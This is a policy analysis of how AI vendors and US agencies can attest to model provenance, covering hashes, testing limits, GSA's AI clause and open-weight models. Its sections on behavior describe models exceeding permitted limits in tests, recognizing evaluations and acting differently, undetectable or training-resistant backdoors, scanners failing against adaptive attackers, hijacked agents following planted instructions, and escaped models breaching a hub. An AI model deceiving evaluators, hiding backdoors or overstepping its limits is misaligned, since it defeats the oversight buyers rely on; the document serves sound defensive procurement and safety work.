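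For a closed model, the agency should ask for hardware attestation. The agency needs only the hashes in the officer's attestation for this, not the weights. If the developer refuses, the agency can run a fixed set of tests when it accepts the service, save the results, and repeat the tests later. Comparing the results may reveal a large change to the model, but it can't show that the original model was the one in the officer's attestation.

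A service that changes every week would need a new attestation every week if each one covered a single version. It is more practical for a machine to sign a record of each version, and for an officer to attest every quarter that the records are complete:

> "From 1 September to 30 November 2026, Example Corp's online service used 13 versions of Example-2 to answer the agency's requests, and no others. For each version, annex J gives the hashes of the weights, system prompt and filter settings, the dates of use, and the results of the tests Example Corp ran beforehand."

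The words "and no others" matter most because a reviewer could use the server logs to disprove them. The agency would also learn about small changes that Example Corp might not consider material enough to report under GSA's clause.

Compression causes a different problem, because it changes every hash even though the model may behave almost identically. Developers and cloud companies often store each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, which halves the size of the files and makes the model cheaper to run. The agency still shouldn't ignore a mismatched hash, because Cai and colleagues warn that compression can affect safety.

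A compressed copy of the model needs its own hashes and a signed record of the conversion, listing the original's hashes, the tool and the settings. If the method is simple rounding, a reviewer who has the original can repeat the conversion far more easily than a training run, and should get the same files. The statements about training data then still apply to the copy, but the evaluation results do not, so whoever compressed the model should run the tests again.

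### Identity and history, not quality

All five methods would work just as well for a bad model. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that their platform would accept poisoned data in the right file format and then sign an accurate bill of materials for the resulting model. Bicakci makes the same point about hardware attestation, which can show that the approved model ran but not that its judgments were sound or unbiased. If Example-2 had gained a backdoor in training, every hash in annex I would still match, and the agency would know only that it had the genuine Example-2.

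## What a development attestation cannot establish about behavior

A developer could follow every practice in the AI profile, attest to them truthfully, and still deliver a model that behaves badly. The developer's tests cover a tiny share of what users will ask, and the model may misbehave only under a condition that nobody tried. The model may behave differently when it detects a test, or it may have picked up a trait from another model through training data that looked harmless. Researchers have made progress in detecting some of these problems, but none of their methods would let an officer promise good behavior. An agency that wants assurance about behavior should instead get the right to test the model, monitor it in use, and require the developer to report problems.

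### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose Example Corp runs 10,000 independent tests of Example-2 and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.03%. At any higher rate, the tests would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so Example Corp can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.03%. At ten million uses a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean about 3,000 failures a day.

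Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer:

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

To bring the limit down to one failure a day, Example Corp would need about 30 million tests without a failure. That might be feasible for short questions that a program can grade, but not for hacking exercises that take hours each.

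The calculated limit can also be too low. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 prompts run 100 times each, and each prompt either always fails or never does, Example Corp has in effect run only 100 tests, and the failure rate could be 3%. If the program that grades the answers misses half of the failures, the limit doubles. Most importantly, the limit holds only if real use resembles the tests. An agency's staff may paste in badly scanned forms or ask about rules that no tester has heard of, and running more of the same tests would not show how the model handles those requests.

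OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is allowed to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%. An officer could attest to this large improvement, but six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added the caveat that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". An attestation that reports no failures should give the number of tests, so that readers can work out how high the failure rate could still be.

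### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Random testing is especially bad at detecting backdoors. If Example-2 misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular phrase, the 0.03% limit would be correct but useless to the agency. The model would almost never fail in ordinary use, but anyone who knew the phrase could make it fail at will.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no practical test could find a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could secretly plant a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank could check the model's accuracy on real applications without noticing the backdoor.

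The paper has two main results, which differ in what the bank can see:

- If the bank can only send the model inputs, a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. Even with the clean version for comparison, the bank could not find a single input on which the two differ in any realistic amount of time. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures.
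- If the bank has the full model and the training data, the result covers only certain simple models, including one kind of network with a single hidden layer. The trainer runs the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, on which some modern cryptography also relies, are too hard to solve.

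Neither result shows that someone could hide a backdoor in a large language model from an expert who has the weights. But the first result is general enough that an agency should not expect to rule out a backdoor by prompting the model through an online service.

The attacker in both results is the company that trains the model, whose officer also signs the attestation. If that company is dishonest, its signature gives little assurance anyway. An honest developer's main concern is outsiders who can plant text in its training data, and the theoretical results for that case are more favorable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that such an attacker has to teach the model a rule for recognizing triggers using only examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and as many labeled examples can learn it too,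 so a rule too hard for the defender is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched this prediction.

Kaneko's result concerns working out a backdoor's rule from examples of its triggers, not discovering that the backdoor exists. A developer that suspects nothing has no such examples. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, and an agency that sees a strange failure should save the exact input.

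Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a buyer could have someone verify the training, including where the random numbers came from. Choi and colleagues' scheme, which computes the random seed from hashes of the data, would give the trainer less choice over these numbers. However, Goldwasser and colleagues expect verification to work mainly when the trainer supplies only computing power. They consider the problem considerably harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, as the leading developers do.

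### Backdoors that survive safety training

A developer's usual safety training may not remove a backdoor that nobody has found. In the 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents", Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors persisted through fine-tuning on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests although the backdoor was still there.

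The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive such training, but it does not measure how often models have one. In later work, fine-tuning on clean data removed some of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but not those in Hu and colleagues' agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a newer kind of adversarial training. It removed backdoors better in the models its developers tested, and they did not need to know the trigger.

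The same paper describes a simple detector that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. On models built like Hubinger and colleagues', the detector's AUROC for recognizing that a model was about to misbehave was above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case higher than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%.) The detector also worked when its training examples did not include the trigger, which is encouraging for monitoring. But researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and a real one might look different inside the model.

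### Scanners for open-weight models

An agency that has the weights can also scan them for backdoors before using the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behavior. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases, and checks whether each phrase affects the model the way a trigger would.

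*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response to a trigger and flagged none of 13 clean ones. When the trigger made the model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

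These are good results for a check that takes little effort, but a clean scan doesn't rule out a backdoor. Suppose one in 1,000 models on a public hub has a backdoor of the kind the scanner catches 36 times in 41. A clean scan reduces the chance that a given model has one to about one in 8,000. If the backdoor is of a kind the scanner can't detect, the chance hardly changes. Flags are also uncertain, because 13 clean models are a small sample. The true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 21%, in which case nearly all the flagged models on that hub would be clean.

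*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) found that a released trigger scanner missed some backdoors. The scanner ranked the true trigger first in one public model but extracted nothing from two others, although their backdoors worked every time. It also did not help with 18 models whose poisoned behavior depended on the kind of task rather than on a phrase. Their median suspicion score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for clean models.

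A scanner that does well on known attacks can also fail completely against an attacker who prepares for it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that identifies part of a backdoor's trigger from the suspect model's weights, without running the model. The method worked on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of 16 models from an attacker who had adapted to it. The paper explains why the method failed but does not offer a fix.

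Microsoft recommends its scanner as one part of a broader defense, and an attestation should treat it the same way. If an officer reports a clean scan, naming the kinds of backdoor the scanner is known to miss would keep the buyer from overestimating what the result shows. The scanner needs the model's weights, so only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to them, can scan a closed model.

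### What access to weights and data adds

A hidden objective is harder to scan for than a trigger, because it may influence many answers slightly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective that it did not disclose, then tested whether four teams of auditors could discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

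The experiment tested one model with one planted objective, so the three successes don't show that auditors would usually find a real one. But the fourth team was in much the same position as an agency that uses an online service. The experiment is a good argument for giving an outside auditor the weights and the data, and another reason for the developer to keep the corpus after training.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to another language after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' activations into simpler features, which separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that recognized the trigger did not necessarily control the behavior. Turning off certain other features did suppress it. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature may therefore still not know what it does. The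 study also started with known triggers, which an auditor may not have.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the internals of a suspect model with those of another model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used Chinese model, prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China stood out more than any other group. The researchers attribute this to deliberate censorship added after pretraining. This example is useful to an agency because nobody had planted the behavior for the experiment, but the researchers still had to include those topics among the prompts. When a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter generated 512 texts freely, only one was related to Harry Potter.

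### Models that can recognize a test

A test is weaker evidence of how a model behaves in everyday use if the model can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured this ability in 12 models by asking each to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. Developers have released stronger models since the study, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the current figures are probably higher.

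Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures describe what models can recognize when prompted, not how often they do so unprompted. Other measurements come closer to that. Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioral tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The share was higher in some of the scenarios that matter most, such as those about resisting shutdown. The trade publication Forkast reported that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

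There is evidence that recognizing a test is connected to how a model behaves in it, though a model can recognize a test without behaving differently. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed models' internal signals of test awareness, and the models' safety-related behavior changed. A model may behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it expects no real consequences, as in Anthropic's 2026 incidents. Reviewers who read a model's written reasoning will catch only part of this, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

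Li and colleagues recommend reporting awareness scores beside test results. An attestation could easily include them, but it would need to name the method used. Using a fixed set of questions instead of choosing the best ones for each model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than the gap between several of the models. Two developers using different methods could therefore report scores that a buyer can't compare.

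The agency has an advantage over the developer in testing the model because it can use real tasks from its own work to write tests that look more like ordinary use than most benchmarks do. It should still expect the model to recognize some of them as tests.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Training one model on text from another can carry over traits that the text doesn't mention. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it often named the teacher's.

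A filter for suspicious words would not have caught this, because no words remained. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers have since transmitted backdoors in a similar way.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and the student came from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher's preference shifts its choice of numbers in a way that depends on its internal structure. A student with the same structure can match those numbers by acquiring the same preference, but there is no reason to expect this of a student with a different structure.

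Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. They used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters. When the teacher and the student came from the same model, 97% of students favored the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. Among those students, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the teacher and the student had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students passed the same threshold, with a median rise of 0.8 points. For a few students, the rise was much larger, as much as 61 points.

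The shared starting point mattered less in another common method, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each possible next word. With this method, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended heavily on the settings of LoRA, which trains only a few added weights. It mostly vanished when they changed the system prompt between training and testing, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights, but only in a small model. The effect seems fragile in many settings, and most experiments have involved harmless preferences, so a model trained on generated text has not necessarily inherited something dangerous.

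An officer can't attest that a model has inherited no unwanted traits, but can attest to facts that affect the risk. Besides naming the models that generated training data, the officer can state whether any of them shares a base model with the product. Example Corp pretrained Example-2 from scratch, so text from its older models is less of a concern than it would be if both generations had been fine-tuned from one base. Testing the teacher (the model that generated the data) is of limited help, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed those preferences.

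### How this differs from ordinary software

An attestation for ordinary software, such as a tax program, doesn't prove that the software has no bugs either, and the table of failure rates above applies equally to it. The officer who signs the Common Form attests that the company looks for vulnerabilities, and few buyers take that as a promise that there are none.

Software can also contain backdoors and recognize tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them.

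Much of the difference in coverage is a matter of degree. A tax program accepts a narrow range of inputs, and a tester can see from the code that it treats every income within a bracket the same way, so one test can stand for many. Someone testing a model has much less reason to assume that it will treat two similar requests alike. However, model backdoors can be easier to find than software backdoors. A software backdoor usually requires the exact password, but Microsoft found that many model backdoors also respond to partial or garbled triggers.

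Language models differ in kind from conventional software in how the product's behavior relates to what its developers did. Volkswagen's software recognized emissions tests because engineers wrote code to do so. If nobody had written such code, an honest, well-informed officer could have attested to that, and a buyer would have learned something important about the car. A language model can learn to recognize tests, or inherit a trait from another model, without anyone writing code for it or wanting it to happen. An officer at Example Corp could truthfully attest that nobody intended either, and the buyer would still not know whether Example-2 has them.

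Repairing a model also differs in kind from repairing conventional software. A programmer who corrects a bug can usually explain why it can't recur in that form, but a developer who retrains a model can show only that the failure no longer appears in tests. Hubinger and colleagues' results show that the cause may still be there. Better tools for examining models' internals could eventually reduce this difference.

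### What to ask for instead

A drafter can make some claims about behavior attestable by rewriting them as claims about the software around the model. For example, an officer can't promise that Example-2 will never try to delete an agency's records, but can attest that the service gives the model read-only access to them. A reviewer can then check the permissions. This works only for harm that a permission can block, which excludes wrong or misleading answers.

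For other claims, the agency needs evidence it can gather itself or rights it can use later:

| Tempting claim | What the officer can attest to | What the contract should add |
|---|---|---|
| "Example-2 fails less than once in a million uses" | Test results, with the number and kind of tests | A right to test on the agency's own tasks, and regular review of live outputs |
| "Example-2 has no backdoor" | Which scans the company ran, and what they found | Access to the weights and data for an outside auditor, and monitoring of the model's actions |
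| "Example-2 behaves in use as it did in tests" | Awareness scores beside the test results | A right to test the live service without warning |
| "Example-2 has no hidden objectives or inherited traits" | Which models generated training data, and which base models they came from | An outside audit, and notice if anyone finds a fault in one of those models |

GSA's clause already gives the government a right to test, but a small agency may have nobody who can design one. Agencies that use the same model would do well to share tests and results, as long as each also tests the tasks only it performs.

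Monitoring can find failures that tests missed, because it covers real use. If an agency's reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen answers a week and the model fails 0.03% of the time, they have about a 26% chance of seeing a failure in any one week and a 98% chance over 13 weeks. Random review would probably miss a backdoor that someone uses only once. To catch that, the agency needs automatic alerts for unusual model behavior, such as contacting an unfamiliar server. If the agency has a no-retention agreement with the developer, it also has to keep its own logs.

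The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends introducing models in stages, monitoring them in use, preparing for incidents, and periodically renewing permission to use them. For an agency, that could mean starting with a low-risk task and deciding after three months of monitoring whether to allow more.

The contract also needs a broader duty of notice than GSA's clause provides. The clause requires notice of certain changes to the model, but a developer can also learn something alarming about a model that hasn't changed. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. An agency that had relied on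 the earlier rating would want to know. A suitable term might read:

> "Example Corp will notify the contracting officer within seven days of learning that Example-2, or a model that generated its training data, has a backdoor or has acted outside its authorized limits, or that a risk rating or test result in this attestation is no longer accurate."

Notice helps only if the agency can act on it. Booth and colleagues advise organizations to consider preparing to stop using a model at any time and continue their work by other means. They also suggest checking that no model makes significant security decisions without a human involved. The agency is responsible for both measures and should have them in place before it gives the model any important work.

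## Who attests for open-weight and third-party base models

Many vendors sell agencies software built on a model that another company trained. The vendor signs the attestation, but only the company that trained the model knows what data it used and how it screened that data, and that company may have no obligation to the agency. The vendor can still attest to which model it chose, where it got the files, and how it checked and tested them. If nobody will attest to the rest, the attestation should list it as a gap.

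### The exemption for third-party components

CISA added the exemption for "third-party open source and proprietary components" only in the final version of the Common Form, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition. The signer still promises to make a good-faith effort on their security and to keep a record of where they came from. This is a sensible compromise for most software. The vendor of a payroll program, for example, may use hundreds of small libraries but still writes the code that calculates pay.

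The vendor of a product built on someone else's model may have written only a web page, a system prompt and some code that passes text back and forth. The model does nearly everything the buyer sees, and the exemption covers the model. The vendor can keep its remaining promises with very little work. An automated scanner might list the model as one component among hundreds and report no known flaws, and the record of origin might be only a download address.

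It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that the vendor reaches over the internet, since the vendor doesn't build that model into its product. If it doesn't, the model could count as a separate cloud service, and the model's developer would sign its own form. An agency can avoid this argument by asking for a separate statement that names the model.

### What task PW.4.4 requires of a company that adopts a model

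The AI profile assigns the checking of a model to whoever adopts it. Under PW.4.4, a high-priority task, it recommends verifying the "integrity, provenance, and security" of an acquired model before using it, and scanning and thoroughly testing it for vulnerabilities and malicious content. The first recommendation also covers parts that a vendor might obtain separately, such as datasets, reward models and adaptation layers (small sets of added weights that adjust a model).

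An adopter of an open-weight or third-party base model can verify the model's integrity by comparing hashes. It can record where it got the model, but usually not how the model was made. It can test the model's security but can't verify that the model is secure, so an officer should attest only to the tests.

The task is also lenient, because the adopter only has to check that components meet its own requirements, so a vendor with no requirements for models has nothing to check. The addendum should therefore set requirements for models, such as a safe file format, a hash or signature from the developer, and a minimum set of tests. PW.4.4 applies throughout a component's life, so the vendor should also attest to how often it checks for newly reported flaws in the model.

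Booth and colleagues recommend that a company record why it selected a model (PS.3.1.R2). Vendors can easily attest to this, and the record shows how carefully they chose. A record that compares three models on security tests reflects more careful thought than one that mentions only the price.

For facts that an adopter can't check, the profile offers an agreement that assigns each task to a company, which works only if the developer will sign it. Open-source licenses typically provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its use, as the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group for smaller technology companies, told GSA. Licenses for open-weight models usually do the same. A vendor that downloads a model under such a license can't add duties to the license afterwards.

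### Four cases

How much goes unattested depends on how the model reaches the agency. In this table, the developer is the company that trained the base model, and the vendor is the company that sells a product built on it:

| | Vendor calls a commercial model through an API | Vendor hosts an open-weight model | Vendor fine-tunes an open-weight model | Agency downloads an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
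| **Training data** | Developer | Developer, if willing | Vendor for fine-tuning data; developer, if willing, for the rest | Developer, if willing |
| **Poisoning defenses** | Developer | Developer, if willing | Vendor for fine-tuning data; developer, if willing, for the rest | Developer, if willing |
| **Weight integrity** | Developer | Developer until release; vendor after download | Developer until release; vendor after download | Developer until release; agency after download |
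| **Evaluation** | Developer for the model; vendor for the product | Developer for its own tests; vendor for the product | Vendor, with new tests | Developer for its own tests; agency for its use |
| **What nobody can attest to if the developer is silent** | Data, defenses and weight integrity | Data, defenses and integrity before release | The same, for the base model | Data, defenses and integrity before release |

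Even with a cooperative developer, nobody in any of these cases can attest that the model has no backdoor or will always behave well.

When a vendor uses a commercial model through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), the model's developer has the records. The vendor is a paying customer, so it can ask the developer for a signed statement and attach it. The vendor should not repeat the developer's claims as its own, because it can't check them. It can attest to its system prompt, filters, tests of the finished product, and the model version it requested. A small vendor may have little influence over a large developer's standard terms, in which case the agency should ask the developer directly.

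A vendor that hosts an open-weight model has the files, so it can attest to their hashes, scan them, restrict who can change them and test the model as much as it likes. It can also promise that the model won't change without notice, which a vendor that relies on someone else's API can't. But it knows no more about the training data than anyone else who downloaded the model.

A vendor that fine-tunes an open-weight model can attest fully to its own training, including the data manifest, the screening and the tests. This can make an attestation look more complete than it is. If the developer trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens and the vendor fine-tuned it on 20 million, the vendor can vouch for one token in 750,000. Fine-tuning data has much more influence per token than pretraining data, but Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor from the base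 model.

The base model developer's evaluation results don't carry over to the fine-tuned model, so the vendor has to test again. The base model may itself be a fine-tuned version of an older one. The vendor should list every earlier model it knows of and say at what point it can no longer trace the model's origins.

When an agency downloads a model directly, no supplier signs an attestation. The Common Form exempts software that an agency obtains free of charge, and GSA's clause doesn't apply because the agency buys nothing. The agency therefore has to carry out PW.4.4 itself. If its staff have the expertise, it can examine the model more easily than a customer of an online service could. The official who approves the system for use should sign an internal record of the checks, so that a later reviewer can see who accepted the risk and on what evidence.

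### How GSA's clause treats open models

The clause does little to close these gaps, but it does define three kinds of openness, which *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* summarizes:

- An open-weight model has public parameters, but its training code and data are not public.
- A fully open model has its architecture, parameters, code and datasets publicly available for inspection. The code includes what the developer used to process data and train the model.
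- An open-LLM component is free, openly licensed software available as source code.

The clause sets requirements on a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. A prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the government, doesn't have to pass these requirements on to subcontractors for fully open models or open-LLM components. Will reported that this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. The exception applies only to passing the requirements on, so the prime contractor may still have to meet them itself.

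One reasonable argument for treating the two kinds of model differently is that outsiders can search a fully open model's data for poison and, with saved checkpoints, re-run parts of the training, but can do neither with weights alone. Still, data that is "available for inspection" may not have been inspected, since it can run to trillions of tokens. The developers of the most widely used open models publish only the weights, so the exception will help few vendors. A model whose developer publishes the training code but not the data doesn't clearly meet either definition, so a contracting officer should ask which category the vendor is claiming and why.

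Flowdown, the duty to pass contract terms to subcontractors, applies only to companies that handle government data, so it doesn't cover a company that only posts weights on a public hub. A vendor that runs those weights on its own servers may have no subcontractor. If it pays a hosting company to run them, that company is a subcontractor but may know nothing about how the model was trained.

The same can happen with a closed commercial model. If a vendor uses the model through a cloud company that keeps all prompts on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data. An agency that expects the clause to apply to the developer should find out where its prompts go.

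The prime contractor must also use "best efforts" to conduct due diligence on its subcontractors. Will presented this as stricter than the June draft, which required "due diligence" itself, but it could also be read as weaker because it only requires the contractor to try. The provision covers subcontractors, so it does not require a vendor that downloads an open-weight model to vet the developer. An agency that wants such vetting has to write PW.4.4 into the addendum.

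### How the drafts changed

GSA's first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), was much stricter. It would have limited contractors to American AI systems with no component that a non-US company had made or controlled. That would have excluded a French model as well as a Chinese one. Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that the ban extended even to open-source data and research.

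In June, GSA replaced the ban with criteria and divided the supply chain into four roles. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, by the lawyers Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), calls the new structure perhaps the most significant change, because duties could reach companies that had never considered themselves government contractors.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
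|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreign models** | Banned, with all foreign components | Contractors must favor US-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed if they add no security risk or foreign control | Foreign-control requirements remain, but contractors need not pass them on for fully open models or open components |
| **Who has duties besides the prime contractor** | Any company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
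| **Prime contractor's duty** | Answer for the provider's compliance, even if it isn't a subcontractor | Exercise due diligence over all four roles | Use best efforts to vet subcontractors |

Under the June draft, a contractor could have used a foreign open-source library more easily than a foreign base model, because a model at the center of a product is hard to call "incidental". The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA to delete that word and to permit foreign open-weight models if the contractor met the usual security and data protection rules.

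### What companies and trade groups argued

Companies that publish models objected to being responsible for data they never see. Nvidia argued that the June draft would shut open models out of federal contracts because their publishers couldn't meet the terms passed down to them (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called those terms "unworkable" for open-weight developers. The Association for Competitive Technology pointed out that the draft's definition of a developer included anyone who publishes a language model. It warned that small developers might stop publishing models, leaving the government dependent on a few large companies.

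Companies that build on other people's models objected to being held responsible for training they didn't do. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how another company's AI behaves, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. According to Will, Microsoft shared the concern about third-party and open models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, argued that contractors can be responsible only for what they control. The Business Software Alliance wanted GSA to limit the clause to developers, since a company that integrates a model can't "flow up" duties to the company that trained it.

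Publishers and integrators both had a point, since publishers don't handle the data and integrators didn't train the model. But if GSA had excused both, nobody would have been responsible for an open-weight model in a government product. GSA mostly accepted the publishers' argument and left the prime contractor responsible for implementing the clause. This makes sense for protecting data, but the prime contractor often can't answer the questions it will face about a model's origins.

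Integrators choose which model to use, which weakens their argument. If a developer doesn't disclose how it screened its data, a contractor can't find out, but the contractor can pick a developer that publishes more or tell the agency what it doesn't know. An agency can fairly require the contractor to explain its choice of model, though not to guarantee how the model was trained.

The Business Software Alliance also argued that many models have a "hidden lineage". Developers routinely fine-tune open models, distill them into smaller ones and release them under new names. Traces of the original model remain in the weights, but the documentation often doesn't mention that model. A contractor would need forensic analysis to identify the original, and might still get no definite answer. The draft didn't specify how far back to look, or how much influence from a foreign model makes a new model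 foreign.

These are good reasons not to require an officer to certify that a model has no foreign ancestry. But they should also worry buyers, because a vendor that can't tell whether its model descends from a Chinese model also can't tell whether it descends from a poisoned one.

The Association for Competitive Technology objected that contractors can't investigate everyone who contributed to an open-source project. It cited a price of $5,410 for the background investigation for a top secret clearance, so checking 200 contributors that way would cost more than $1 million. The objection is strong for software libraries, which may have contributors all over the world, but weaker for a large open-weight model, because a single, publicly known company usually trained it.

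Commercial interests were also at stake. Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that run open models, said at its January 2026 press event that such models generate one in four tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026). The letter, which more than 230 companies eventually signed, defended open-weight models while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese ones. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond when Will asked for their reactions to the final clause, and Microsoft declined to comment.

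### Evidence that the risks are real

US government tests support some of the concern about Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its weights. It found that agents running on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, that same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The DeepSeek models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the US models.

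CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad, so some readers will suspect a slant. But the weights are public, so anyone who doubts the results can run similar tests. The figures describe models from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The tests found weak safeguards and political bias, but they did not show a backdoor planted for use against the United States. An agency could have discovered both problems by testing, without any statement from DeepSeek.

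An agency that wants to use an open-weight model can't assume the government has tested it. According to Will, White House officials said in August 2026 that the government would review only closed models for security risks, though this could change as the technology advances.

Malicious files are a more ordinary danger and have little to do with a developer's nationality. Developers often save models in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when someone opens the file. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. One gave a remote attacker control of the computer that loaded it. A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, described two models whose malicious code Hugging Face's scanner had failed to flag.

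A vendor can avoid most of this danger by accepting weights only in formats that store numbers and no code, such as safetensors. Booth and colleagues advise developers to consider such formats (PW.6.1.C1). An officer can attest to the format of the weights, and a reviewer can check the claim in minutes. The vendor also has to review any program code that comes with the model, because an unsafe script can do harm even if the weights file is safe.

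The vendor should get the hashes from somewhere other than the hub, since intruders can break into a hub, as OpenAI's escaped models did at Hugging Face.

### Who should vouch for the base model

A vendor that builds on an open-weight model should attest to its own work under PW.4.4: why it chose the model, what it checked and what it found. It would be simpler for the agency to have the vendor vouch for the whole product, because the agency has a contract with the vendor and can stop paying it. But the vendor's signing officer would be guessing about how the model was trained, and careful vendors might refuse to sign an attestation that careless ones would accept.

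The original developer could publish a standing attestation, a single signed statement about a particular release that every vendor and agency can use. This would be the best source of facts about training data, poisoning defenses and the security of the weights before release. It would take a large developer little effort, since the facts about a finished release don't change and its hashes identify it permanently.

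A developer that gives its model away has little reason to take on the risk of attesting, and no contract would require it to tell agencies about flaws it discovers later. A false statement on a public website may not carry the same criminal liability as one on the Common Form. A US agency would have almost no practical way to enforce anything against a developer in China.

Agencies can give base-model developers a reason to provide a standing attestation by favoring products whose base models have one. The companies that signed the open-weights letter want agencies to use these models, so some of them might agree. The letter describes open-weight models as ones "that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run". This access helps with testing, but inspecting the weights doesn't reveal what the developer trained them on. A standing attestation would supply some of the missing information.

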